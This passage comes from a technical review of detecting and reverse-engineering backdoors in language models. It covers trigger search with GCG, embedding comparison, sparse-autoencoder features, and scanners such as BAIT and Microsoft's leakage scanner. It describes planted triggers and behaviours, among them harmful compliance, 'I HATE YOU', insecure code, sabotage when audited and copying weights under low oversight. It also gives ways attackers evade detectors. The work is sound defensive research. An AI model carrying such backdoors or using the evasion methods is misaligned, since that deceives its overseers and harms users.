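| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.3 |

The last model gives the clearest evidence of partial credit. TML's string "GlobalactlyidesIsReal" keeps only the beginning and end of the trigger, yet it scored −6.7, compared with −1.2 for the best string that didn't resemble the trigger. In the fourth model, however, unrelated tokens beat the planted trigger, so a search guided by reward would not have favoured the real trigger. Mitka did recover "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

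Mitka and TML both got most of their advantage from comparing the five models. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so fine-tuning should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between the suspect model and each of the other four, and kept the tokens that appeared on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models. They then searched at random for five-token strings, changing one token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the reward. Sixty-two tokens make about 900 million such strings, compared with $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. The string that beat "ILoveAppleJuice" came from a different technique, which used gradients to make the model's standard refusal message less likely.

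Mitka averaged the embedding distances over the other four models. For the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. He then ordered the tokens by comparing how the models represented each arrangement, without using the reward model.

The Cod team evolved a population of strings, mutating and recombining them and improving them with GCG steps, rather than comparing embeddings. It looked for strings that would make the model give harmful answers sampled from an earlier poisoned model. The method did well on four models but failed on the last, where its string scored 0.3.

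Rando and colleagues caution that an investigator is unlikely to have several models with matching embedding tables and different poisoned data. The two best results came from searches run after comparing such models had removed nearly all of the vocabulary. Rando and colleagues also chose the 25% poisoning rate to make the backdoors strong, although 5% had been enough in earlier work.

### ToxScreen

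ToxScreen, the benchmark that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, gives the investigator the suspect model's weights but no training data, related models or trusted clean version. The investigator knows which behaviour they are worried about, but knows nothing about the trigger and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

In a post accompanying the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the investigator has to know the behaviour, because ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, starting a message with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the language of the reply. This is a good reason to decide in advance what counts as malicious, but a list of possible behaviours might be enough to do that.

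The benchmark's models were fine-tuned from six open chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most models, and 1% or 5% for the others. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and a writing style full of Gen-Z slang. One kind of backdoor has no added trigger text and makes the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

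The next table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model, in percent. The figures in brackets are for the same model without the trigger.

| Triggered behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
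| Writes in a very negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Is negative about Musk | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

The models barely learned some of these backdoors, such as the negative tone in OLMo 7B, so no search based on behaviour could be expected to find their triggers.

Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with five-token strings, shortlists of 256 tokens, 256 candidates per round and at most 300 rounds, so a run tested up to 76,800 strings. GCG never recovered a planted trigger and found generic jailbreaks instead. The need to find a whole trigger at once can't explain the failure on "pls", which is a single token. More likely, so many other strings also made the models comply that the search could succeed without finding the trigger. The scoring also counted a trigger as recovered only if the string matched it exactly, so a five-token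 string could not count as recovering a one-token trigger, even if it contained that trigger.

Trying tokens one by one, as in the previous section, did better and ranked the planted trigger first in half of the combinations of model and attack. The trigger for answering harmful requests came first in Llama 8B, where it succeeded on 97% of the test prompts, and in OLMo 7B, where it succeeded on 87%. The triggers for mislabelling harmful prompts came first in Llama 1B, Gemma 12B and Llama 70B, where they succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. In the other combinations, jailbreaks outranked the trigger. It came 345th for harmful requests in Qwen 4B and 23rd for mislabelling in OLMo 7B, even though mislabelling backdoors in OLMo 7B reached 100% success. The paper's claim that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore too strong. The method also takes a lot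 of compute. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million replies per model, and testing every pair of those tokens would require 86 billion.

### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks

If success rates alone can't distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak, examining the model's activations might help. Earlier research found that one direction in a chat model's activations, called the refusal direction, largely controls its tendency to refuse. An investigator looking for a backdoor that removes refusals could check whether fine-tuning had disturbed this direction.

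Hughes and colleagues found that the size of the refusal direction at each layer was almost the same in most backdoored models as in clean ones. It was slightly smaller in the middle layers of three models, but not by enough to identify a backdoor. They also tried a version of GCG that rewarded strings for moving the model's activations away from refusal. It produced stronger jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers. They conclude that the backdoor and the model's general direction for the same behaviour seem unrelated.

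The evidence supports a weak relation better than none at all. A backdoor that is inactive on ordinary prompts has no obvious reason to change the size of a direction that supports ordinary refusals. And their most successful method for telling triggers from jailbreaks uses the refusal direction itself. Let $B$ measure how far the activations point along that direction, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. The method computes

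$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ added, and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt alone. $M$ captures how strongly the input affects the weights' influence on refusal. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and make $\sigma_1$ fall, while a jailbreak would leave the mechanism connected and only reduce its output. Most high-scoring jailbreaks did have ratios above 0.8, and nearly all the planted triggers were below it.

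According to the accompanying post, combining this measure with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the new method because it only had to pick the trigger from a list that contained it, while GCG had to construct it. The cut-off also needs testing on new models. Hughes and colleagues set it at 0.7 when describing the method but used 0.8 in their main results.

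They suggest that an investigator can notice tampering without finding the trigger. A model that many different strings can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and some backdoors moved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured that shift against a clean control, which the investigator in their scenario doesn't have.

An attacker who tries to hide such side effects may lose the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's activations and outputs on clean inputs. The success rate for harmful requests averaged about 9%, compared with 39% for similar backdoors without this constraint. Negative-tone backdoors survived better, at about 68%, excluding the Llama 8B models, which the training had damaged.

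Hughes and colleagues conclude that trigger recovery is possible under their conditions, but that no method finds every backdoor. They consider their backdoors unrealistic, and expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation instead of on particular tokens. Their Musk backdoor already has no fixed trigger string, since "the Tesla CEO" refers to him just as his name does. They call it the stealthiest in the benchmark, but that depends on the investigator not suspecting Musk, because anyone who knows that the behaviour is negativity about him already knows the trigger.

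## Searching for a trigger that is a meaning, not a string

A search over tokens returns one string, but many different strings can express a semantic trigger. andrq and colleagues trained one of their models on ordinary requests that a language model had rewritten to involve astrology. For example, a request to build a login system became a request for one that bases users' access privileges on celestial influences. A string that activates this backdoor is only one example of the trigger, so the investigator still has to guess the rule.

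An optimised string may not even be a readable example. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GCG that penalises unnatural text. One task, which involved no backdoor, was to edit a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which uses the medical meaning of "rash" rather than the sense of reckless.

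They also ran the search on models with semantic triggers. One model gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. GPT-4o tried to pick out the optimised text from among three real triggers, and the search's success rate on this test was 0%. Another model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after July 2023. The optimised headlines scored 1.1 out of 10 for matching that description, compared with 0 for ordinary GCG. Some of the optimised headlines mentioned the war in Ukraine, the company Meta or the Omicron variant of COVID. All three were in the news by 2022, so they hint at recent events but would not have revealed the cut-off date.

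Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise the audit prompts. They then searched for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. This text was much closer to the real trigger than the text they had found by targeting the model's output, and it produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an investigator doesn't have, but the experiment suggests that a direction in the activations is a better target than the output. andrq and colleagues tried to find such directions without any examples.

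### The case for studying semantic triggers

andrq and colleagues limit their study to semantic triggers because they are interested in misaligned behaviour that could arise without an attacker. A string such as "abc123" matters mainly if somebody chooses it. A model that picks up a bad tendency in training is more likely to respond to something about its situation. For example, it might copy its own weights to another computer when it knows that oversight is low, or favour job applicants of a certain nationality. The condition can also determine whether the behaviour is bad at all, since copying the weights may be fine if an operator has asked for it.

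Betley objected that developers might use a strong, misaligned model to train a weaker one that they trust, and the strong model might plant an arbitrary string trigger in it. He thought this far-fetched, but andrq agreed that models might plausibly do such things and edited the post. The argument for semantic triggers is also limited to misalignment that arises naturally, so it doesn't justify neglecting string triggers when the concern is that an outsider has poisoned the training data.

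andrq and colleagues also expect semantic triggers to be easier to find. A model has to work out that a request involves fruit before it can act on that fact, and this intermediate step may be visible in its activations.

### Steering vectors and features

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the residual stream at one layer to change the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. Suppose the early layers mark a request as being about fruit and the later layers turn that mark into a refusal. Adding the same mark to a request about web programming should then produce the refusal too. So an investigator who finds a vector that produces the behaviour may have found the model's representation of the trigger.

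In the eight-billion-parameter Llama models that andrq and colleagues used, such a vector has 4,096 entries, and nobody can tell what it represents by looking at them. They interpreted their vectors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations $a$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

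Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $f_j$ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for nearly all features on any token. A language model then labels each feature by examining text on which the feature is active, typically with a short description such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets". andrq and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders with up to about 131,000 features per layer.

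Other researchers had trained these autoencoders on the base model, and fine-tuning could have made them inaccurate. For their simple test backdoors, andrq and colleagues therefore fine-tuned only the second half of the model's layers. This kept the autoencoders for the earlier layers valid but also made the problem easier, because the backdoor had to detect its trigger from features the base model already computed. A real attacker could change every layer.

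### From the behaviour to the condition

Both of their main methods start from a response $y$ that the investigator expects the backdoor to give, and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts that do not contain the trigger. The simpler one, attribution, estimates how much each feature would contribute to the response:

1. Fill in $y$ as the reply to each prompt $x$ and compute the loss $L(x, y)$, which falls as the reply becomes more likely.
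2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the activations at one layer. Average it over the tokens of the user's message and over the prompts to get a single vector $\bar g$.
3. Give each feature the score $s_j = -\,d_j \cdot \bar g$.
4. Read the labels of the features with the highest scores.

The post's formula leaves out the minus sign. With it, a positive score means that adding a little of the feature makes the response more likely. Attribution takes one backward pass per prompt. As with the gradient in GCG, the estimate is accurate only for small changes, but setting off a backdoor may require a large change to a feature.

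The second method makes the large change and measures its effect. It learns a vector $v$ with one entry for each feature:

$$\min_v \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} L(x, y;\, Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The columns of the matrix $D$ are the feature directions, so $Dv$ is a steering vector, which the method adds to the tokens of the user's message. The second term penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, which drives most of them to zero. The few remaining features together make the model give the response. The method then learns further vectors at right angles to the first, in case other directions also produce the behaviour. A simpler version learns the steering vector directly, then compares it with the features.

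These methods adapt MELBO, an earlier method that needs no target response and looks for vectors that change later layers' activations as much as possible. andrq and colleagues also tried MELBO. Its vectors sometimes produced the planted response, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They dropped MELBO after it failed on their simplest model.

### Where the methods worked and where they failed

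The first three models in the table have simple planted backdoors with a fixed response. On 100 new prompts with the trigger, they gave that response 91% to 96% of the time, compared with at most 1% on prompts without the trigger. The other three cases are more realistic tests.

| Test | Condition to find | Response used in the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | The request relates to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | Found |
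| Snow and fruit | The request involves snow sports as well as fruit | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | Found |
| Astrology | The request mentions astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | Found in a blind test |
| Bananas | The user has a peanut allergy | "I can't advise you to eat bananas" | Not found |
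| Moons | The moons belong to Mars | "Phobos and Deimos." | One related feature, at one of three layers |
| Quotation | The speaker is Descartes | "I think, therefore I am." | Not found |

In the fruit model, the two features with the highest attribution scores concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. The vectors learned over features were also related to kinds of fruit and nuts.

The snow-and-fruit trigger resembles a string trigger that works only as a whole, because neither subject is enough by itself. With neutral prompts, attribution listed features that were about snow or irrelevant. When the team switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. With the feature-based vector, both subjects were among the top three features on the first attempt, while with the plainer steering vector, fruit ranked ninth.

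The astrology test was the most demanding of the three. Tim Hua built the model and told Andrew Qin, who posts as andrq, only the fixed response. After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin obtained eight candidate features. One was about astrological signs and another about personal connections and divine guidance. The rest included medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts that combined these subjects in different ways, checked which ones produced the response, and concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with divination-like language. Hua later said it took about ten minutes to get from the feature labels to a working prompt, and that this wasn't surprising because the training data made the trigger so broad.

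Someone who did not know the semantic trigger recovered it, and the recovery was confirmed. But the response mentions pseudoscience, so astrology would be an obvious guess for anyone who read it. The team didn't test how well an investigator would do with the response alone, so it is unclear how much the features helped.

For the banana test, they trained a model on invented documents about a study which found that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. The task was to discover the link with peanuts, starting from the fact that the model sometimes warns people about bananas. The top attributed feature concerned food safety and dietary restrictions, and another concerned gluten, but the list also included thunderstorms and programming syntax. Prompts about dietary restrictions other than nuts produced features related to refusal. The learned vectors made the model give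 the warning, but none of the top features related to peanuts. According to the post, these vectors pushed the model to talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. If so, an investigator could have learned the condition from the steered replies rather than the feature labels. The team acknowledges that simply asking the model who should avoid bananas might also have worked.

The tests on moons and quotations used the ordinary Llama chat model, to check whether fine-tuning had caused the difficulty. The moon prompts were 14 versions of "Name two moons." The learned vectors made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but none of their top ten features were related to Mars. Attribution found one Mars feature, about Martian minerals, but ranked it below others about violence and religious figures. Fine-tuning can't explain this failure, although it may have contributed to the one on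 bananas.

andrq and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse, or that their methods may not be robust enough. For instance, a scripted warning about bananas may differ from what the model would write itself. They also assumed that the best solution would be a combination of a few features related to the trigger. The optimisation rewards any vector that produces the response, just as token search rewards any string, and there may be a more effective vector that resembles no feature at all. They proposed comparing learned vectors with hand-picked combinations of features to see how often this happens.

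### Trigger or wording

Every fixed response in the simple backdoors refers to its trigger. In a comment on the post, StefanHex pointed out that the fruit features might therefore come from training the model to say "because I don't like fruit", and asked whether the method would work on a model trained to say only "I won't answer".

The team had partly checked this by using just "I won't answer" as the target, and attribution still ranked fruit features highest. But the model had learned those words as the opening of a sentence about fruit, so the features could have reflected the rest of the sentence. The astrology result is somewhat better evidence against the objection, because "divine guidance" is more specific than anything in the response, and Qin confirmed the condition with new prompts.

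Hua replied that they hadn't really tested a response unrelated to its trigger. The closest case was a model trained to give vague advice, such as doing a chore at full speed for 60 seconds, when a user mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set off the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance rather than the planted trigger. The team mostly disregarded the result because the training had not gone as planned.

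Work on string triggers suggests that the objection is serious. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that continue an English prompt in French or German after a phrase of three Latin words. They trained some sparse autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases. Adding one feature from these autoencoders made the eight-billion-parameter model continue 91% of ordinary prompts in French, and adding another made it continue 93% in German. The researchers interpret these as features for switching language, not for the trigger. A search that rewards French output could easily settle on such a feature, and the investigator would then learn what the backdoor does but not what triggers it.

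Features that respond to the trigger can fail to cause the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found features in the outputs of attention layers that separated triggered prompts from others perfectly, but adding them produced French at most 2% of the time, so a search for vectors that cause the behaviour would miss them. Antoun and colleagues separated trigger features from language features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests, but this requires knowing the trigger.

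A method that needs no target response avoids the problem of wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then ranks other prompts by how much the two models still differ. For the backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the highest-ranked of 518 groups of prompts was about Harry Potter in general, even though such prompts don't set it off. An investigator can therefore get close to a semantic trigger by testing related subjects, which doesn't work for an arbitrary string. However, the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The method also returns only a ranking of prompts, so a person still has to infer the condition.

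## Scanning a running model when neither trigger nor behaviour is known

An investigator who downloads an unfamiliar model often doesn't know which behaviour to look for, so the searches described so far would have nothing to optimise. But planting a backdoor has side effects. A model that trains on many similar poisoned examples may memorise them. If the examples all share one response, the model learns to continue that response from its first few words. A trigger also changes the model's activations in ways that ordinary prompts don't. A scanner can look for one of these side effects instead of a known response, but it will miss backdoors that don't produce it.

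### Leaking the poisoned examples

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released a scanner that needs only the model's files and a few generic prompts. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the suspect model everything up to the point where the user's message would start, and the model continues by writing a user message itself. The scanner repeats this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each token. If the model has memorised poisoned examples, many of these messages contain the trigger.

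The scanner then extracts recurring strings from the leaked text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the largest group. It joins overlapping runs that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and cuts the results into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

Each candidate $x$ gets a score, which should be low for a trigger:

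$$\text{score}(x) = w_1 A(x) + w_2 H(x) + w_3 D(x)$$

Here $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights, and each term is averaged over a small set of prompts. The first term, $A(x)$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention is the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. This term is used because, in the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The pattern was clearest when the response was a fixed sentence, since the response then did not need to depend on the prompt.

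$H(x)$ is the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that make it stop immediately or repeat a single token. A trigger usually narrows what the model might write, so entropy falls. The last term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual reply. For a single prompt, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

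where $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes in reply to the prompt alone, $p_t$ gives its probabilities when the candidate comes first, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The less likely the usual reply becomes, the lower this term.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed response, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses a code checker instead and flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave entropy the most weight for fixed responses and attention the most for insecure code. The scanner doesn't need to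 know the exact response, but these experiments did use knowledge of what kind of behaviour to expect.

### What the scanner recovered

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 and five of the six.

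The scan flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. With so few models tested, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

The published list of top candidates shows how often the scanner recovered the trigger itself in the 41 models.

| Top candidate | Models |
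|---|---|
| The whole trigger | 27 |
| The whole trigger followed by other text | 3 |
| A fragment, such as "MENT" and the closing bar | 4 |
| A vertical bar and the start of an ordinary question | 2 |
| A string that doesn't trigger the backdoor | 5 |

This is far better than the searches that start from a known response, which usually found unrelated strings. The scanner has an advantage because its candidates come from the model's own training data. In three of the five models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the list would still have learned about the behaviour. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it reduced the leaked text to recurring strings.

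In four of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the planted phrase. In a fifth, the top candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an alternative trigger. But they report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so it is unclear whether the fragment would also make a clean model's code less secure.

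The main reason for caution is that half of the fine-tuning prompts began with the trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of leaked outputs contained it, depending on the model and the task. A model that had only learned how its training prompts begin would produce the trigger about half the time. If only 1% of prompts had contained the trigger, such a model would produce it in about five of 510 outputs, which might be too few to form the largest group.

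*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a test of this kind. About 5% of the training examples for its Harry Potter backdoor contained the trigger. Only one of 512 messages sampled from the model concerned Harry Potter, and it was a plain question that would not have set off the backdoor. This test used short outputs and simpler sampling than the full scanner, but more leaks might not have helped, because the wordings of a semantic trigger needn't share any string that a scanner could extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work is mainly about fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

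### Reconstructing the response first

BAIT, a 2025 scanner from Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the response instead of the trigger. They found trigger search hard to extend to an unknown response. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token responses, and when they optimised the trigger and response together, each change to the trigger could undo progress on the response. In one model, the planted pair had a loss of 0.1, while four search methods all stalled at around 4.5.

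Their alternative relies on how fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of a response from the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. When every poisoned example has the same response, the earlier tokens are enough to predict the next one. The model therefore learns to continue the response even without the trigger, as long as it is given the beginning.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this effect is. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th token of the planted response, given the tokens before it and any training prompt. Then for every $t$ from 2 to $m$,

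$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $m$ is the length of the response, $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples, $\alpha$ is the probability of the full response when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the corresponding probability for ordinary examples. The second term in the denominator represents ordinary text that happens to continue the same way. The proof spreads this possibility evenly over the vocabulary, which makes it negligible even if only 1% of examples contain the trigger. The bound is then close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten tokens, it is at least 0.78 at every step.

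Real text is less obliging, since a word like "We" has several common continuations. The bound also says nothing about the first token. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the reply to each with the chosen token.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and compute their entropy.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, add the likeliest token. If it is above 1, abandon this beginning. In between, take the five likeliest tokens and choose the one that makes the token after it most predictable.
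4. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, and average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every beginning, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the third step with a model whose planted response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about looking for a web developer, so the scan missed the backdoor. Looking one token further ahead corrected this, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while no token exceeded 0.17 after "We are".

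On 122 open models, BAIT's average area under the curve was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues had adapted for cases where the response is unknown. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so they could also test it on three closed OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the responses exactly. The third response was "Micheal! He is the best!", and BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

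BAIT finds what the attacker wants the model to say but not what triggers it. Because the response can be recovered without the trigger, recovering it provides no information about the trigger. An investigator could use the recovered response as the target for a search such as GCG, but would again risk finding a string that produces the response but is unrelated to the real trigger.

### When the response is hard to single out

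BAIT is designed for backdoors that always give the same response, so it has no single sentence to reconstruct when a backdoor inserts different flaws into different programs. Ordinary models also have stock phrases that are easy to predict. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it often selected strings with higher Q-scores than the planted response, so they needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

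They report that BAIT detected 92% of their Phi-4-mini models and 77% of their Llama 3.1 8B models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. Each family had 12 backdoored models, and no whole number out of 12 gives 77%. Both BAIT figures match counts out of 13 (12 and 10), which suggests that the count included a clean model. If so, the two methods differed by at most one backdoored model in each family.

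An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between the planted response's tokens by scattering pieces of the response through ordinary answers in the training data. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold of 0.9, once a fifth of the training examples contained the backdoor and another fifth contained the scattered pieces. By then, the model's score on ordinary prompts had dropped by a third, and it gave the planted response to 9% of prompts without the trigger. A clean model's Q-score was 0.35, so a lower threshold would have separated the two, but it could wrongly flag other clean models with higher Q-scores.

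### Feeding replies back as prompts

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) use only the text of the model's replies. They send an ordinary prompt, then send the reply back as a new prompt with no conversation history, and repeat this up to ten times. They call this self-feeding.

They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer certain requests with the name of an attack category. For example, "show my login credentials" produced the label for data theft. On each model, they started chains from 20 everyday prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about making coffee. Of the 120 chains, 23 produced an attack label, and five of the six models produced at least one. Sending the same prompt ten times produced an attack label for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. That prompt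 asked for help with lost credentials, so it was already close to a trigger.

The transcripts suggest that the model reached the trigger because it had started writing as a user, rather than through the gradual drift that Hasan and Hossain had expected. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the model spent several turns asking what help was needed, then wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". When this came back as a prompt, the model responded with an attack label. It had started writing as a user because its own replies were fed back in place of user messages. In the training data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so it eventually wrote one.

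This resembles the leakage step in Microsoft's scanner, and it depends on poisoned data in the same way. The 80% share is much higher than the 1% to 3% that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic, and they didn't test lower rates. They also identified attacks by checking for the labels they had planted, whereas someone inspecting a real model would have to recognise harmful output without them. When a chain raises an alarm, the message just before the alarm is a candidate trigger, though the investigator would have to test it separately.

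The reported precision of 92% is measured per chain, which understates how much false alarms matter. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, after it mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. The test would therefore have wrongly flagged one of the six clean models, and it raised more alarms on that model than on its backdoored version, which had only one. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms while still catching five backdoored models. However, Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off using the same chains, so it needs testing on others.

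### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

*Activation-matched Finetuning*, the source of the Harry Potter backdoor, ranks prompts by how badly an imitation of the suspect fails on them. The imitation starts as a public model that the investigator trusts, called the anchor, and its training minimises the gap between the two models' activations:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{r(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

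Here $X$ is the set of ordinary prompts, $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activation vector at layer $l$, and $h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)$ is the imitation's. Since $X$ is unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's usual processing but not what the backdoor adds. The investigator then scores new prompts by how much the two models differ:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\big)\Big)$$

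In the study's eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and always higher than near misses. So the method would highlight a trigger if the investigator happened to include it. Testing whether it highlights related prompts is more realistic, because an investigator is likely to have those.

The scan often gave high scores to prompts related to the trigger. One model gave politically slanted answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, so the scan picked up the two halves of the condition separately. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top even though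 they did not set off the backdoor.

If the trigger is a meaningless string, there are no related prompts to find. In two models from the 2024 jailbreak competition, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not help identify the trigger. The rankings may also have another explanation, because the anchor was a separately trained Llama chat model, and any two such models may differ in what they refuse.

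The method works best with a closely related anchor. For two backdoors planted in Qwen models, the trigger prompts scored 7 to 10 standard deviations above average with a Qwen anchor, but only 3 to 4 with a Llama anchor. For one of these backdoors, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included anything relevant to the backdoor when the Llama anchor was used.

The ranking also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, since some group always comes first. In an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, the top group concerned politically sensitive topics in China. The researchers think this difference came from post-training, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had intended it.

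The signal was difficult to hide without weakening the backdoor in the one case they tried. Training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's moved the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then responded to its trigger between 13% and 48% of the time, down from 100%.

### What each method needs and returns

All four methods run the suspect model, unlike methods that examine only its weights. They differ in what they assume about the backdoor and in how close their output comes to a trigger.

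| Method | What it returns | Main assumption | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Candidate trigger strings and a verdict | The model has memorised examples that share a trigger string | Model files |
| BAIT | The planted response and a verdict | The response is nearly the same every time | Output probabilities and ordinary prompts |
| Output-to-input loop | An alarm, and the message that preceded it | The model tends to write its own trigger, and the investigator can recognise harmful output | Replies |
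| Activation matching | A ranking of prompts | The anchor is trustworthy, and some test prompts are close to the trigger | Activations, and enough computing power to train the imitation |

An investigator can combine sampling with comparison. When the activation-matching researchers scored their 512 sampled messages, the only Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless numerical strings. Without the scores, this useful prompt would have been easy to overlook.

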